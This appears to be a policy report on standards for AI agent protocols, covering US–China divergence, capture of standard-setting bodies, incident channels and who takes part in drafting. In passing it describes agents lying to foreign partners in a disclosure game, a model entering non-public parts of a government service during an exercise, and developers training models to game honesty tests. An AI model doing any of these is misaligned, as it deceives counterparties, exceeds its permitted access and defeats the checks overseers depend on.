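Behaviour could differ by bloc even if both countries adopted the same rule. In the disclosure game, a penalty of 8 is enough to keep agents honest when one cheat in four is caught. If the authorities punished only half of the proven cases with a foreign victim, the expected penalty for cheating a foreigner would fall from 2 to 1, less than the 2 that an agent gains by cheating an honest partner. The supplier's agent would then do best to tell Chinese customers the truth and lie to American ones.

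### What is pulling the blocs apart?

China plans to make its identity codes compulsory, while NIST leaves companies to choose their own identity systems. SESEC thinks China will very probably develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and the ITU. If those bodies accepted them, China's approach to identity could spread well beyond its own market.

American export controls are also tightening. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. The Next Web reports that these sales are capped at half of Nvidia's sales in the United States.

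These controls have little direct effect on message formats, because an A2A message does not depend on which chips the agents run on. But they can make joint work on standards legally risky. In May 2019 the United States restricted the supply of American technology to Huawei. Some American companies then held back in standards meetings, unsure whether discussing a draft with Huawei's engineers would break the rules. The Commerce Department did not confirm that the companies could take part until June 2020.

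Both sides also restrict foreign models. Texas banned the Chinese model DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia banned it from federal government devices a few days later. Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to its public, and many must register. Such rules affect which models can power agents in each country, but they do not stop those agents from exchanging messages with agents built on banned models. A government worried about prompt injection might restrict those messages too.

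### What is holding them together?

In February 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo became Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation, the consortium that hosts the American protocols. Chinese services also use those protocols within China. Alipay, for example, released an MCP server in April 2025 that lets agents handle payments. Some American companies, in turn, use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model for its customer-service agent.

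Chinese organisations were also well represented when the IETF discussed agent protocols in Vienna. Of the 368 people on the IETF's attendance list, 82 (22%) gave a Chinese company, university or public body as their affiliation. They included 36 people from Huawei, counting staff of its American research company Futurewei, and 16 from China Mobile. Anthropic had two attendees and OpenAI one. About 40 people gave no affiliation, so the Chinese share may be higher.

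Attendance shows that Chinese companies want a say in a common protocol, but they may want it to resemble their own. *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, supports both readings. Li, Liu and colleagues, who wrote it, work for China Telecom, a Beijing university, a Beijing laboratory and the software company AsiaInfo. Their diagram includes both A2A and MCP, so they accept the American formats.

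Their identity system looks much more like the Chinese national series. An agent must register with a local agent gateway, which is mainly a directory and checkpoint rather than a translator. A management centre authorises the agent and issues its credentials, and the gateway gives it an identity code. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway*, by Sun and Zhang (2026) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also requires every agent to obtain such a code.

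Li and colleagues allow for more than one authority. Each gateway keeps a list of the outside domains it trusts, and searching for agents in those domains is optional. The retailer's agent could therefore find the Chinese supplier only if the operators on both sides had chosen to trust each other. The IETF has endorsed neither draft, but they suggest that identity will cause more trouble than message formats.

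### WAPI, a compulsory standard that failed

China has tried to impose its own system of trust on a shared format before. In 2003 it issued WAPI, a security standard for wireless networks, and ordered makers of Wi-Fi equipment to support it. WAPI used the same radio technology as Wi-Fi but had its own way of checking identities and encrypting data.

The government disclosed the encryption method only to selected Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, often a competitor. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China instead. China postponed the requirement indefinitely in April 2004 after the US government protested. ISO and IEC members rejected WAPI in March 2006 and approved the IEEE's rival security standard.

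WAPI survived, and by 2009 Chinese regulators were approving phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone in China went on sale that October without Wi-Fi, and Apple released a version with both in 2010. Manufacturers paid to include a feature that few networks used.

A compulsory identity code could fare better. China has published its agent standards openly, so foreign developers can read them without a local competitor's help. China also depends less on foreign suppliers than it did in 2004, because its companies now build capable models themselves. The outcome may be closer to the phones of 2010 than to the retreat of 2004, with a foreign supplier's agent carrying a Chinese code for Chinese customers and another credential for everyone else. Supporting both would be easy in software, but the supplier would have to satisfy two authorities, and either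 could cut it off from part of its business.

### How did three kinds of 3G become one 5G?

Mobile telephony shows that rival formats can merge when each side benefits from the common one. In 2000 the ITU approved several radio standards for 3G. Europe and Japan backed W-CDMA, many American companies backed CDMA2000, and China backed TD-SCDMA. When China licensed 3G in January 2009, it assigned each of its three operators a different one of these standards. Customers who switched operators often needed a new phone.

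The split narrowed with 4G. In November 2008, Qualcomm, the main company behind CDMA2000, dropped that standard's planned successor and supported LTE, the 4G standard that grew out of the European and Japanese camp. LTE had a second mode that suited China Mobile's frequencies, so China Mobile could join without abandoning its approach. 3GPP, a partnership that includes standards bodies from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, completed the first full 5G standard in June 2018.

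Money explains much of this, because a single standard let manufacturers sell the same chips and phones almost everywhere and let companies from several countries earn royalties on the patents it included. The merger still took 18 years from the ITU's decision in 2000. Agent protocols could merge faster because nobody has to replace radio masts, and companies that already run both A2A and AIP would save money by dropping one.

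A shared 5G standard did not make governments trust one another's suppliers. Australia effectively barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, two months after 3GPP finished the standard. In July 2020, Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Huawei's equipment followed the same standard as its competitors', but both governments objected to the company that made it. A common agent protocol would not remove that kind of objection either.

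### What do existing international agreements cover?

Four international efforts could, in principle, help to join the blocs. None has a rule on how one company's agent should treat another's.

| Effort | Does it cover agents? | Does it bind? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | As part of non-military AI in general | No | Nobody |
| Network of national AI institutes | Yes, through joint tests | No | Nobody; members compare test results |
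| Council of Europe convention | Its definition of an AI system is broad enough | Yes, for countries that ratify it, once it is in force | A conference of the parties, which reviews governments' reports |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Probably, if an agent causes a serious incident | No binding text published | No procedure published |

The UN General Assembly created its dialogue in August 2025 and scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, so its membership is broader than that of any of the other three. But it is a forum for exchanging views, and the Trump administration opposes giving international bodies control over AI.

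The network of AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. In July 2025 it reported on a joint exercise that tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks in several languages. The testers gave agents tasks but did not have them negotiate with one another. The members could extend this work to false stock reports. A shared test would make their results comparable but would not oblige anyone to use an agent that passed.

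The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The United States signed under President Biden, but China did not. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies. It would offer little help to a retailer that loses sales because of a deceptive agent.

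### The US–China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that two years then passed without another official dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

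In September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of an incident in the White House's account. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert.

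Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention that agreement. It reports only that Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Because the two governments describe the same meeting so differently, they are unlikely to agree soon on standards for agents, such as what counts as a misleading statement by a sales agent.

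### The case for recognising each other's agent identities

An agreement could cover only agents' identity, not their conduct. Passports work in a similar way. A border officer can check electronically that the issuing government signed the data on a passport's chip. The passport identifies the holder but does not prove that the holder is honest, and the officer can still refuse entry.

For agents, each government would list the registries it accepts at home and publish the keys needed to check their signatures. Every listed registry would confirm that a real company is responsible for each agent and would answer automated queries about whether the agent's identity was still valid. If the Chinese supplier broke its promise, the retailer could send its evidence to the registry and learn which company to pursue. Each country would keep its own conduct rules and could still block any agent it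 considered dangerous.

The web already has a private version of this arrangement, in which browsers accept certificates from issuers in many countries and drop issuers that misbehave. In March 2015 Google discovered that an Egyptian company had issued unauthorised certificates for Google's websites, using authority from the Chinese issuer CNNIC. Within weeks, Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting new certificates from CNNIC. That protected users without a treaty, but it also let two American companies decide whether a Chinese institution's certificates would be trusted abroad. A government would probably want a right of appeal before it let foreigners decide whether to trust its agent registry.

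States could abuse such an agreement. A state could register its spies' AI agents under the names of ordinary companies. It could also revoke a supplier's identity for political reasons, which would make the supplier's agent look untrustworthy abroad. The agreement should therefore require a registry to give a reason for each revocation and leave foreign customers free to keep trading with the supplier.

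The United States also has no national registry for China to recognise. The US government could instead publish a list of private identity companies that meet a common test, but that would take time. It might also object on principle. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Mutual recognition should be easier to defend against that objection than a common rulebook, because it needs no world authority.

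### The case for incident contacts

The United States and China have already agreed on an incident channel, so defining its purpose would be a smaller step than mutual recognition. One model is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It specifies which accidents a country must report and what details it must provide, such as the time, place and nature of the release. Both countries are parties to it.

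A similar definition for AI could cover an agent that breaks into a foreign system or spreads harmful instructions to other agents. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, a quick explanation could have mattered a lot. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, so other countries would need their own contacts.

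Governments may be reluctant to use the channel, since reporting an incident reveals a weakness to a rival. They may also refuse to answer, as China's defense minister did when the US defense secretary called in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Semafor reports that some critics think AI talks with China could backfire, and that even some supporters are wary of trusting Beijing.

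The channel could still work despite those worries if it doesn't depend on trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in a long-running unofficial dialogue describes the talks as resting on "mutual interest" instead. Each government would rather hear about a runaway agent from the other than discover it alone. That interest is weaker for ordinary commerce. Neither government is likely to contact the other over a false report about 1,500 cases of water, so the retailer and supplier would still need a contract, a deposit or a court.

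## How do dominant firms capture standard-setting?

A company captures a standard when it uses its control of the process to get a rule that favours it and that a balanced body would not have chosen. It can gain control by filling committee seats, supplying chairs and editors, arriving with a finished draft, running the tests, or taking its proposal to a friendly standards body. Companies also do these things for good reasons, so a list of who took part can't prove capture.

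### When does influence become capture?

Suppose a developer's engineers persuade the A2A steering committee to adopt their method of signing Agent Cards. The developer has captured the standard if engineers with no stake would have picked another method, and the developer won because it controlled the committee and sells an identity service that its method favours. If those engineers would have picked the same method because it is the most secure, the developer has influenced the standard without capturing it.

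An investigator can estimate what a balanced standards body would have decided, for example by recounting a vote without the members whom an interested company recruited. A proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by four votes after steel producers had recruited 230 members, so a recount without them would reverse the result. If there was no vote, the investigator can ask whether a different rule would have protected customers equally well while burdening rivals less.

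### Eleven late voters

In 2006 ISO and IEC approved OpenDocument, a format for office documents that several of Microsoft's competitors supported. Microsoft wanted the same status for OOXML, the format of its Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, partly because some governments preferred software that used recognised open formats. Microsoft submitted its specification to Ecma, which published it as an Ecma standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to ISO and IEC's joint committee under the fast-track process (ISO, 2008).

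The specification ran to about 6,000 pages, and the ballot lasted five months. Google (2007) complained that this was too little time to review it, that undocumented features would stop other companies from implementing the format, and that parts of the format depended on Microsoft's own formats. Google sold a competing office product, but anyone could check these objections against the text.

Approval required yes votes from two-thirds of the joint committee's participating countries, not counting abstentions. Eleven countries upgraded to participating status late in the process. The September figures below come from *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML*, a blog post by a critic of the format, and the March figures come from BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval*.

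| | Yes | No | Abstain | Yes, as a share of yes and no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 earlier members, September 2007 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| 11 late joiners, September 2007 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| All 41, September 2007 | 17 | 15 | 9 | 53% |
| All 41, March 2008 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 75% |

The blogger had predicted that most late joiners would vote yes at Microsoft's urging, but acknowledged that the motive was only an inference. eWeek quoted an opponent of the format who accused Microsoft of "committee-stuffing activity". The evidence from Sweden is more direct. Many Microsoft partners joined the Swedish committee just before its vote, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part and voting yes. Because one company had voted more than once, the Swedish standards body annulled the vote, and Sweden abstained.

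After the September defeat, the committee condensed 3,500 comments into just over 1,000 issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008, discussed the issues they considered most important and settled the rest by voting. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for OOXML to pass. South Africa and Venezuela were among the countries that appealed, without success.

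The late joiners may not have decided the result. If they voted in March as they had in September, the thirty earlier members must have split 15 to 7, or 68% in favor, which was just enough to pass. So recounting the vote without the late joiners doesn't prove capture. The hurried review is a better reason for suspicion, because a body with no stake in the outcome would probably have spent more than five days on 1,000 issues.

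Extra seats would be less useful to a company that wanted to change MCP, because the protocol's maintainers decide on the text, not the Agentic AI Foundation's paying members.

### Who sits on Europe's AI committee?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21, their committee for AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counts 143 people. Most were found on LinkedIn, where they said they belonged to the committee or others described them as involved, and a few came from conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

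The sample is incomplete, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. It agrees that industry had a majority and defends this on the grounds that technical standards need industry's knowledge.

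A year later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts replied or who counted as independent.

How consultants describe themselves could explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample called themselves independent, industry's share would drop from 55% to 38%. Whether that label is fair depends on who pays them, which they don't have to disclose.

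Some of the national committees that decide how countries vote in JTC 21 publish lists of their members, which are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French and British committees, and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. The lists also show how a multinational can gain influence over several countries' votes, by joining the committee of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled realising that people from seven countries who had made similar points in a meeting "all have the same line manager".

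### Editors and first drafts

An officer on one national committee told the researchers that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards, so a headcount doesn't show who writes the text. Editors therefore matter a great deal. Among the ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, the researchers could identify the editors of seven. Six of these had an editor from a company, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

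A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and then became JTC 21's editor for the same subject. According to an expert who worked on both committees, large American companies pushed Europe to adopt that text as its quality management standard. Companies that already followed it would have had little to change. The dispute held up the work for more than a year, until the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. Some interviewees suspected the delay was deliberate but offered no proof.

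The companies didn't get the outcome they wanted, because the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable and later listed a separate European standard. Their influence was considerable but fell short of capture on this point, and the Commission's power to refuse a listing probably helped prevent it. Companies also don't hold every important post, since an association of small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group on quality and risk management.

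Agent protocols have no comparable outside reviewer. MCP and A2A each began as a single company's finished design, so later contributors had to argue for changes rather than help write the original. MCP's rule that every proposal needs a prototype keeps out ideas that don't work, but it also favours companies that can pay engineers to build something the maintainers may reject.

### Software and tests

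Many programmers install a ready-made software kit and never read the specification behind it. If an MCP kit and the specification disagree, most agents will follow the kit. Whoever maintains the kit can then change the standard in practice without winning a vote.

Tests can have the same effect. Suppose a future version of A2A lets an agent write a promised delivery date in several formats, but the official test accepts only the format one developer's agents use. The bottling company's agent would follow the specification and still fail the test. The company would either rewrite the software or switch to that developer.

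Conduct tests are more vulnerable to capture. Any developer might train its model to pass a public honesty test, but a developer that helps write the test can start training before its competitors.

### Choosing a friendly body

A company can also avoid an unsympathetic committee by taking its proposal to another standards body, which economists call forum shopping. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how a standard's sponsor chooses among bodies that give different weight to its profit.

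*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) restates the model, in which users gain *a* + *b* + *c* from adopting a standard. Everyone can see the standard's basic appeal, *a*. Only the body that examines the standard learns its hidden quality, *b*. The sponsor can add a concession, *c*, such as giving up a licence fee. Users adopt the standard if the body endorses it and they expect the total to be at least zero.

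Suppose hidden quality is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 4. A strong format has a basic appeal of −1, so users need to expect a hidden quality of at least 1. Endorsement from a lenient body that rejects only the worst quarter of proposals is enough, because the proposals it endorses range from −2 to 4 and average 1. A weak format has a basic appeal of −3, so users need to expect at least 3, and its sponsor must go to a strict body that endorses only the best quarter.

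Now suppose the sponsor earns 10 if users adopt its format with a fee and 7 without one, and that dropping the fee is worth 1 to users. If the weak sponsor drops the fee, it can use a body that endorses the best half. Its expected profit rises from 2.5 (a quarter of 10) to 3.5 (half of 7), so it makes this concession. The strong sponsor would be certain of approval without a fee and would earn 7, but it expects 7.5 if it keeps the fee and takes a one-in-four risk of rejection. It therefore keeps the fee and still uses a more lenient body than the weak sponsor.

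Chiao and colleagues tested this on 59 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They used bylaws, websites, a survey and interviews to record how far each body favoured sponsors and what concessions it demanded from them, such as royalty-free patent licences. Bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions, even after the researchers allowed for differences between industries. These bodies also tended to work in more mature fields, which the researchers took as a sign of more attractive technology.

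The link between friendliness and concessions was considerably stronger where a body had many competitors, as one would expect if sponsors were shopping around. This counts against the simpler explanation that sponsors who run a body write lenient rules for themselves. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers included only surviving bodies that they found through lists and referrals, and recorded formal rules that courts might not enforce.

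MCP and A2A fit the model loosely. Google handed over A2A two months after launch and kept no veto. Anthropic kept MCP for thirteen months. By then the protocol was well established, so Anthropic could give up less control, and one of its employees still holds a veto. But two cases can't confirm a theory, and both companies may have had other reasons for their choices.

Forum shopping isn't capture if users know that a body is lenient and can ignore its endorsement. It does more harm when a company can use a lenient body's approval to get a stricter body's. Microsoft did this with OOXML, since Ecma's endorsement gave it access to the fast track at ISO and IEC. Governments choose their forums too. The European Commission reportedly left ETSI out of its request for AI standards because American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there.

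### Which rules could favour an incumbent?

A biased rule for agents would probably look neutral on paper. One example is a rule that sets a default directory. If the retailer's agent searches for a new water supplier only in its own developer's directory, that developer's other customers may appear first, and a bottling company that runs an open-weight model may not appear at all. A balanced body would let the retailer choose the directory and require all directories to support the same kind of search.

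Certification costs can shut out small companies even if no rule excludes them. Suppose a test costs $40,000 and agents must repeat it whenever their model changes, which happens four times a year. The total is $160,000 a year, which is $8 per customer for a developer with 20,000 business customers, but the bottling company, which runs its own model, has to cover all of it alone. The standard could avoid the repeated tests by instead certifying a small program that checks the stock database and signs offers, since that program stays the same when the model changes.

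A developer that issues its customers' agent identities has power over those who want to leave. A business that switches to a competitor may have to start again with a new identifier and no record of the promises its agent has kept. Mobile phone users had a similar problem until regulators made operators let them keep their numbers. An agent's identifier and record should belong to the business it acts for.

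Rules that make a developer's own agents easier to trust are the hardest to judge. A standard might waive the supplier's $10,000 deposit if the company hosting its model vouches for the version in use. This improves safety because the retailer learns that nobody has tampered with the model. But a supplier that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no host to vouch for it. If an independent auditor could give the same assurance and the drafters refused to accept it, that would be good evidence of capture.

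### Which remedies would work?

Limiting each company to one vote works well in a consortium, provided the limit covers subsidiaries and any consultants the company pays to represent it. It is harder to apply at ISO or CEN, where countries vote and one company can sit on many national committees. Those bodies could at least fix the list of voting countries before a proposal arrives. That would have excluded the eleven countries that joined late from the OOXML vote, though it might not have changed the final result.

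Balance rules, which stop any one kind of member from holding a majority, depend on members being labelled honestly. The disagreement over JTC 21 shows how much the balance can depend on how consultants are classified. A cap on votes would avoid the Commission's objection to conflict-of-interest rules, because developers' experts could still attend and speak. Balance among voters also does little to limit the influence of the few people who write the text, so a conduct standard should have at least two editors, with only one from a developer.

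Open tests are the best protection for message formats. Anyone should be able to run them, add a case that the official software fails, and see the reason if the maintainers reject it. A new feature should also work in software from a company with no ties to the proposer, which would expose undocumented features like those Google complained about. A conduct standard would also need some secret tests, held by an auditor, so that developers couldn't train for them.

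Disclosure lets outsiders find out when a company has packed a committee, though it can't prevent it. Each proposed change to an agent standard should name its author's employer and, if the author is a consultant, the client. The inquiry into JTC 21 shows that officials may be slow to insist on this. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the inquiry's decision of 25 November, which called for more openness but found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them.

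Strict rules at one body could also drive sponsors to another. Lerner and Tirole, in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, find that partial regulation makes society worse off when a standard is attractive. That is a reason to apply the conditions to buyers' choices rather than to a single body. Governments and supermarket chains could refuse to require any agent standard whose authors hide their funding or keep its format tests private. MCP spread without such buyers requiring it, so their refusal would matter more for conduct standards, which need large buyers to require them.

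## Who represents users, civil society and poorer countries?

Consumer groups, trade unions, small firms and poorer countries can take part in some way in most of the bodies that could write agent standards, but few can afford to do so often enough to influence a text. Their absence matters most for conduct standards, because an agreement between two agents can harm people who have no agent in the negotiation.

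### Who can lose when agents cooperate?

Suppose the retailer's and supplier's agents are completely honest about the late delivery. They work out that the supplier can send 1,000 cases by Thursday if it turns away small shops that week and puts its bottling staff on a night shift. Both companies are satisfied, and in the disclosure game cooperation raises their combined payoff from 2 to 6. But if the shops and workers together lose more than 4, the four groups as a whole would have been better off if the agents had not cooperated.

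A disclosure rule can also hurt the person an agent works for. If a standard obliges agents to answer every question truthfully, a retailer's agent could ask a shopper's agent how urgently she needs the water it is ordering, learn that she has a newborn baby and charge her more. She would probably never read the clause that allowed this. A right to refuse to answer would protect her, but retailers on the committee would have little reason to propose it.

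A deadline could cause similar trouble in poorer countries. If a standard treats a minute's silence as a refusal, a supplier in rural Malawi whose connection often drops will lose orders to competitors with better networks. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) suggests that countries set up working groups on how AI standards work where internet access is limited. Such a group would probably spot this problem, which engineers in California might miss.

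A large group may have a lot at stake even though each member has little reason to take part. If the disclosure clause costs ten million shoppers 50 cents a year each, they lose $5 million in total, but none of them would spend a day on a mailing list to save 50 cents. A retailer that gains $500,000 from the clause can easily pay someone to defend it.

### What does it cost to take part?

The IETF charges no membership fee, and in a notice about its 2026 prices it calls the meeting fee "the sole potential monetary cost of participation". According to *Meeting Registration Fee Waivers*, the IETF offers an unlimited number of free remote places and doesn't ask participants why they need one. At the Vienna meeting in July, 397 people used this offer, 59% of remote attendees, according to IETF (2026). They saved about $313 each. Free in-person places are scarcer. The IETF granted 14 of 26 requests,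 and, according to its wiki, these waivers don't cover travel.

Time is the larger expense. In a survey of its community, IETF (2026) found that regular participants spend a median of six hours a week on IETF work. That adds up to nearly eight working weeks a year, which the bottling company would have to pay for. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* adds that, by the IETF's estimate, people need 15 to 20 years to feel they understand its processes well.

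The ITU charges for membership. Most companies paid 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join its standards arm, while a small firm from a developing country paid 1,987.50 francs to join one study group, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023).

Language is another barrier. The ITU provides interpreters in six languages at plenary sessions, but most of the detailed drafting happens without them. ITU (2024) reports that between 2022 and 2024 it translated ten of the Recommendations approved through its faster approval procedure. Message formats for agents would normally go through that procedure, so an engineer in Senegal might never be able to read them in French.

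### How many people come from poorer countries?

The World Bank and ISO surveyed national standards bodies in 2025. The table gives the average for each income group, with the median in brackets.

| | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC committees each country took part in, 2024 | 20 (3) | 41 (5) | 125 (48) | 228 (70) |
| Delegates each country sent to ISO committees' plenary meetings, 2024 | 9 (1) | 14 (3) | 65 (5) | 525 (58) |

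The medians are more informative, because a few active countries raise the averages. Only 13 of ISO's 24 low-income members answered the survey, and those too stretched to reply probably take part even less. The gap is especially wide in information technology, where low-income countries make up 1.4% of the countries on ISO's committees, compared with 13.1% in food and agriculture.

Among IETF participants who chose to answer a survey, 3.2% came from Africa and 3.1% from Latin America in 2025, according to an IETF summary. Business accounted for 53.3% and civil society for 9.2%. *Global Standards, Local Voices*, by Silva, Silva and colleagues, used meeting records and found lower shares, 0.9% for Africa and 1.3% for Latin America and the Caribbean. Those records go back decades, to when even fewer participants came from these regions, so the current shares may lie between the two sets of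 figures.

### Do the existing arrangements change standards?

The European Union funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standard-setting. Regulation 1025/2012 allows the EU to fund one organisation for each group and requires European standards bodies to encourage these groups to take part. At CEN and CENELEC, the organisations can comment on drafts but cannot vote on the final text.

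Consumer groups have won changes to standards. European safety standards for household appliances once left out children and people with disabilities who used them without supervision. ANEC, the consumer organisation, campaigned against the exclusion, and CENELEC amended the standards to cover these users.

There is less evidence for AI. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a 2025 task force that helps consumer experts join JTC 21, the European AI committee. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains the committee's work to outsiders. But ongoing projects are confidential, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes, so outsiders can't tell which clauses the funded groups have changed.

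ISO pays for delegates from eligible developing countries to attend meetings on their national priorities. Some national standards bodies in rich countries also pair with one in a poorer country to train its experts, as an interviewee explains in CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026). The World Bank found that a standard is more likely to be among a country's five bestsellers if that country helped write it. But countries tend to join committees whose standards they already need, so this doesn't show that the country changed the text.

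ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility published in 2010, is a better example. The Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies jointly led the work, and experts represented consumers, governments, industry, workers, campaign groups and researchers. ISO also agreed with the International Labour Organization that the text would be consistent with international labour standards, so workers' interests affected the content. But the work took more than five years and produced voluntary guidance that companies can't use for certification.

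Campaigners have also influenced the IETF. In 2015 it approved error code 451, which a website can show when a legal demand has forced it to block a page. Some engineers had resisted adding the code. The free-speech group Article 19 and Lumen, which runs a database of takedown requests, wanted a code that would let them search for censorship automatically. The working group's chair later gave this as one reason for accepting it.

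There is less evidence that the human-rights guidelines in RFC 8280 (2017) work. The Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation of the IETF, produced them. They include questions for protocol designers, such as whether a protocol reveals who its users are or makes censorship easier, but designers are free to ignore these questions. Code 451 is older than the guidelines, so it can't be evidence that they work.

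Each country has an equal vote at the ITU, but voting at the end gives a country little power to change the text. In *Resolution 44* (2024), ITU members acknowledged that developing countries' participation is "often limited to the final approval and implementation stages". The ITU also funds some delegates' attendance. It awarded 318 of the 763 fellowships that eligible delegates requested between 2022 and mid-2024, but these figures don't show whether anyone changed a Recommendation. Campaign groups face a further obstacle because states can object to their membership. Some experts have joined their country's delegation instead, which works only as long as they agree with their government.

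A consortium can also give outsiders a role. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), made up mainly of technology and news companies, standardises labels that show where a photo or video came from. A label that had to name the person filming could endanger someone recording police violence. WITNESS, a human-rights group that supports such people, joined the coalition and helped lead its study of possible harms. The standard doesn't require a file to identify its maker, though the companies might have made that choice anyway. OHCHR recommends the study as an example for other standards bodies. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* also calls for oversight after a standard is finished, when people start using it in unexpected ways.

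### Who has taken part in agent standards?

Like C2PA, the Agentic AI Foundation is a consortium made up mostly of companies. On 18 May 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that 43 organisations had joined the consortium in about three months. They included one consumer group, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, but no trade unions or human-rights groups. Membership doesn't give Consumer Reports a vote on MCP's text, but the group could press the commerce working group to let a shopper's agent refuse questions.

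The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was a chance to hear from developing countries, but all six speakers at its session on agent standards were US officials or representatives of American AI companies, according to dig.watch. None spoke for India, consumers or workers. Developers in India and Kenya can benefit from using American protocols, but that doesn't give them a say in what the protocols require.

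At the same session, the head of CAISI, the US centre for AI standards, announced meetings to hear from people in education, healthcare and finance. He suggested that hospitals might be holding back from using agents because they can't check how agents handle personal data. Patients care about that too, but the meetings were meant to find out what stops organisations from adopting agents, not whether patients want hospitals to use them.

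The UN human rights office (OHCHR) approached the IETF directly on 20 July 2026, three days before the Vienna session on agent protocols, with a talk to the research group behind RFC 8280. Its slides, *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), list agentic AI among the subjects on which the office wanted feedback. They also describe draft guidelines for the ITU, with 15 questions for a committee to consider before work starts, once it has a draft and again before adoption. If the ITU adopts the guidelines, its agent projects could be an early test of them, since most are not due to finish until 2027 or later.

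Developing countries have raised the issue at the ITU themselves. In January 2026 South Africa submitted a paper titled *Contribution on Participation in Plenary Deliberations and Decision-Making by Developing Countries*. The title is public, but only people with an account for the ITU's standards arm can read the paper.

The EU's AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum in which companies, academics and civil society advise the European Commission, including on standards. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* objects to how the forum is being set up. So far, civil society groups have complained mostly about access to the process and hardly at all about particular rules for how agents should behave. This is partly because few such rules exist, which is also a reason to bring these groups in now, before companies build products around a first draft.

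### Is broad participation worth the delay?

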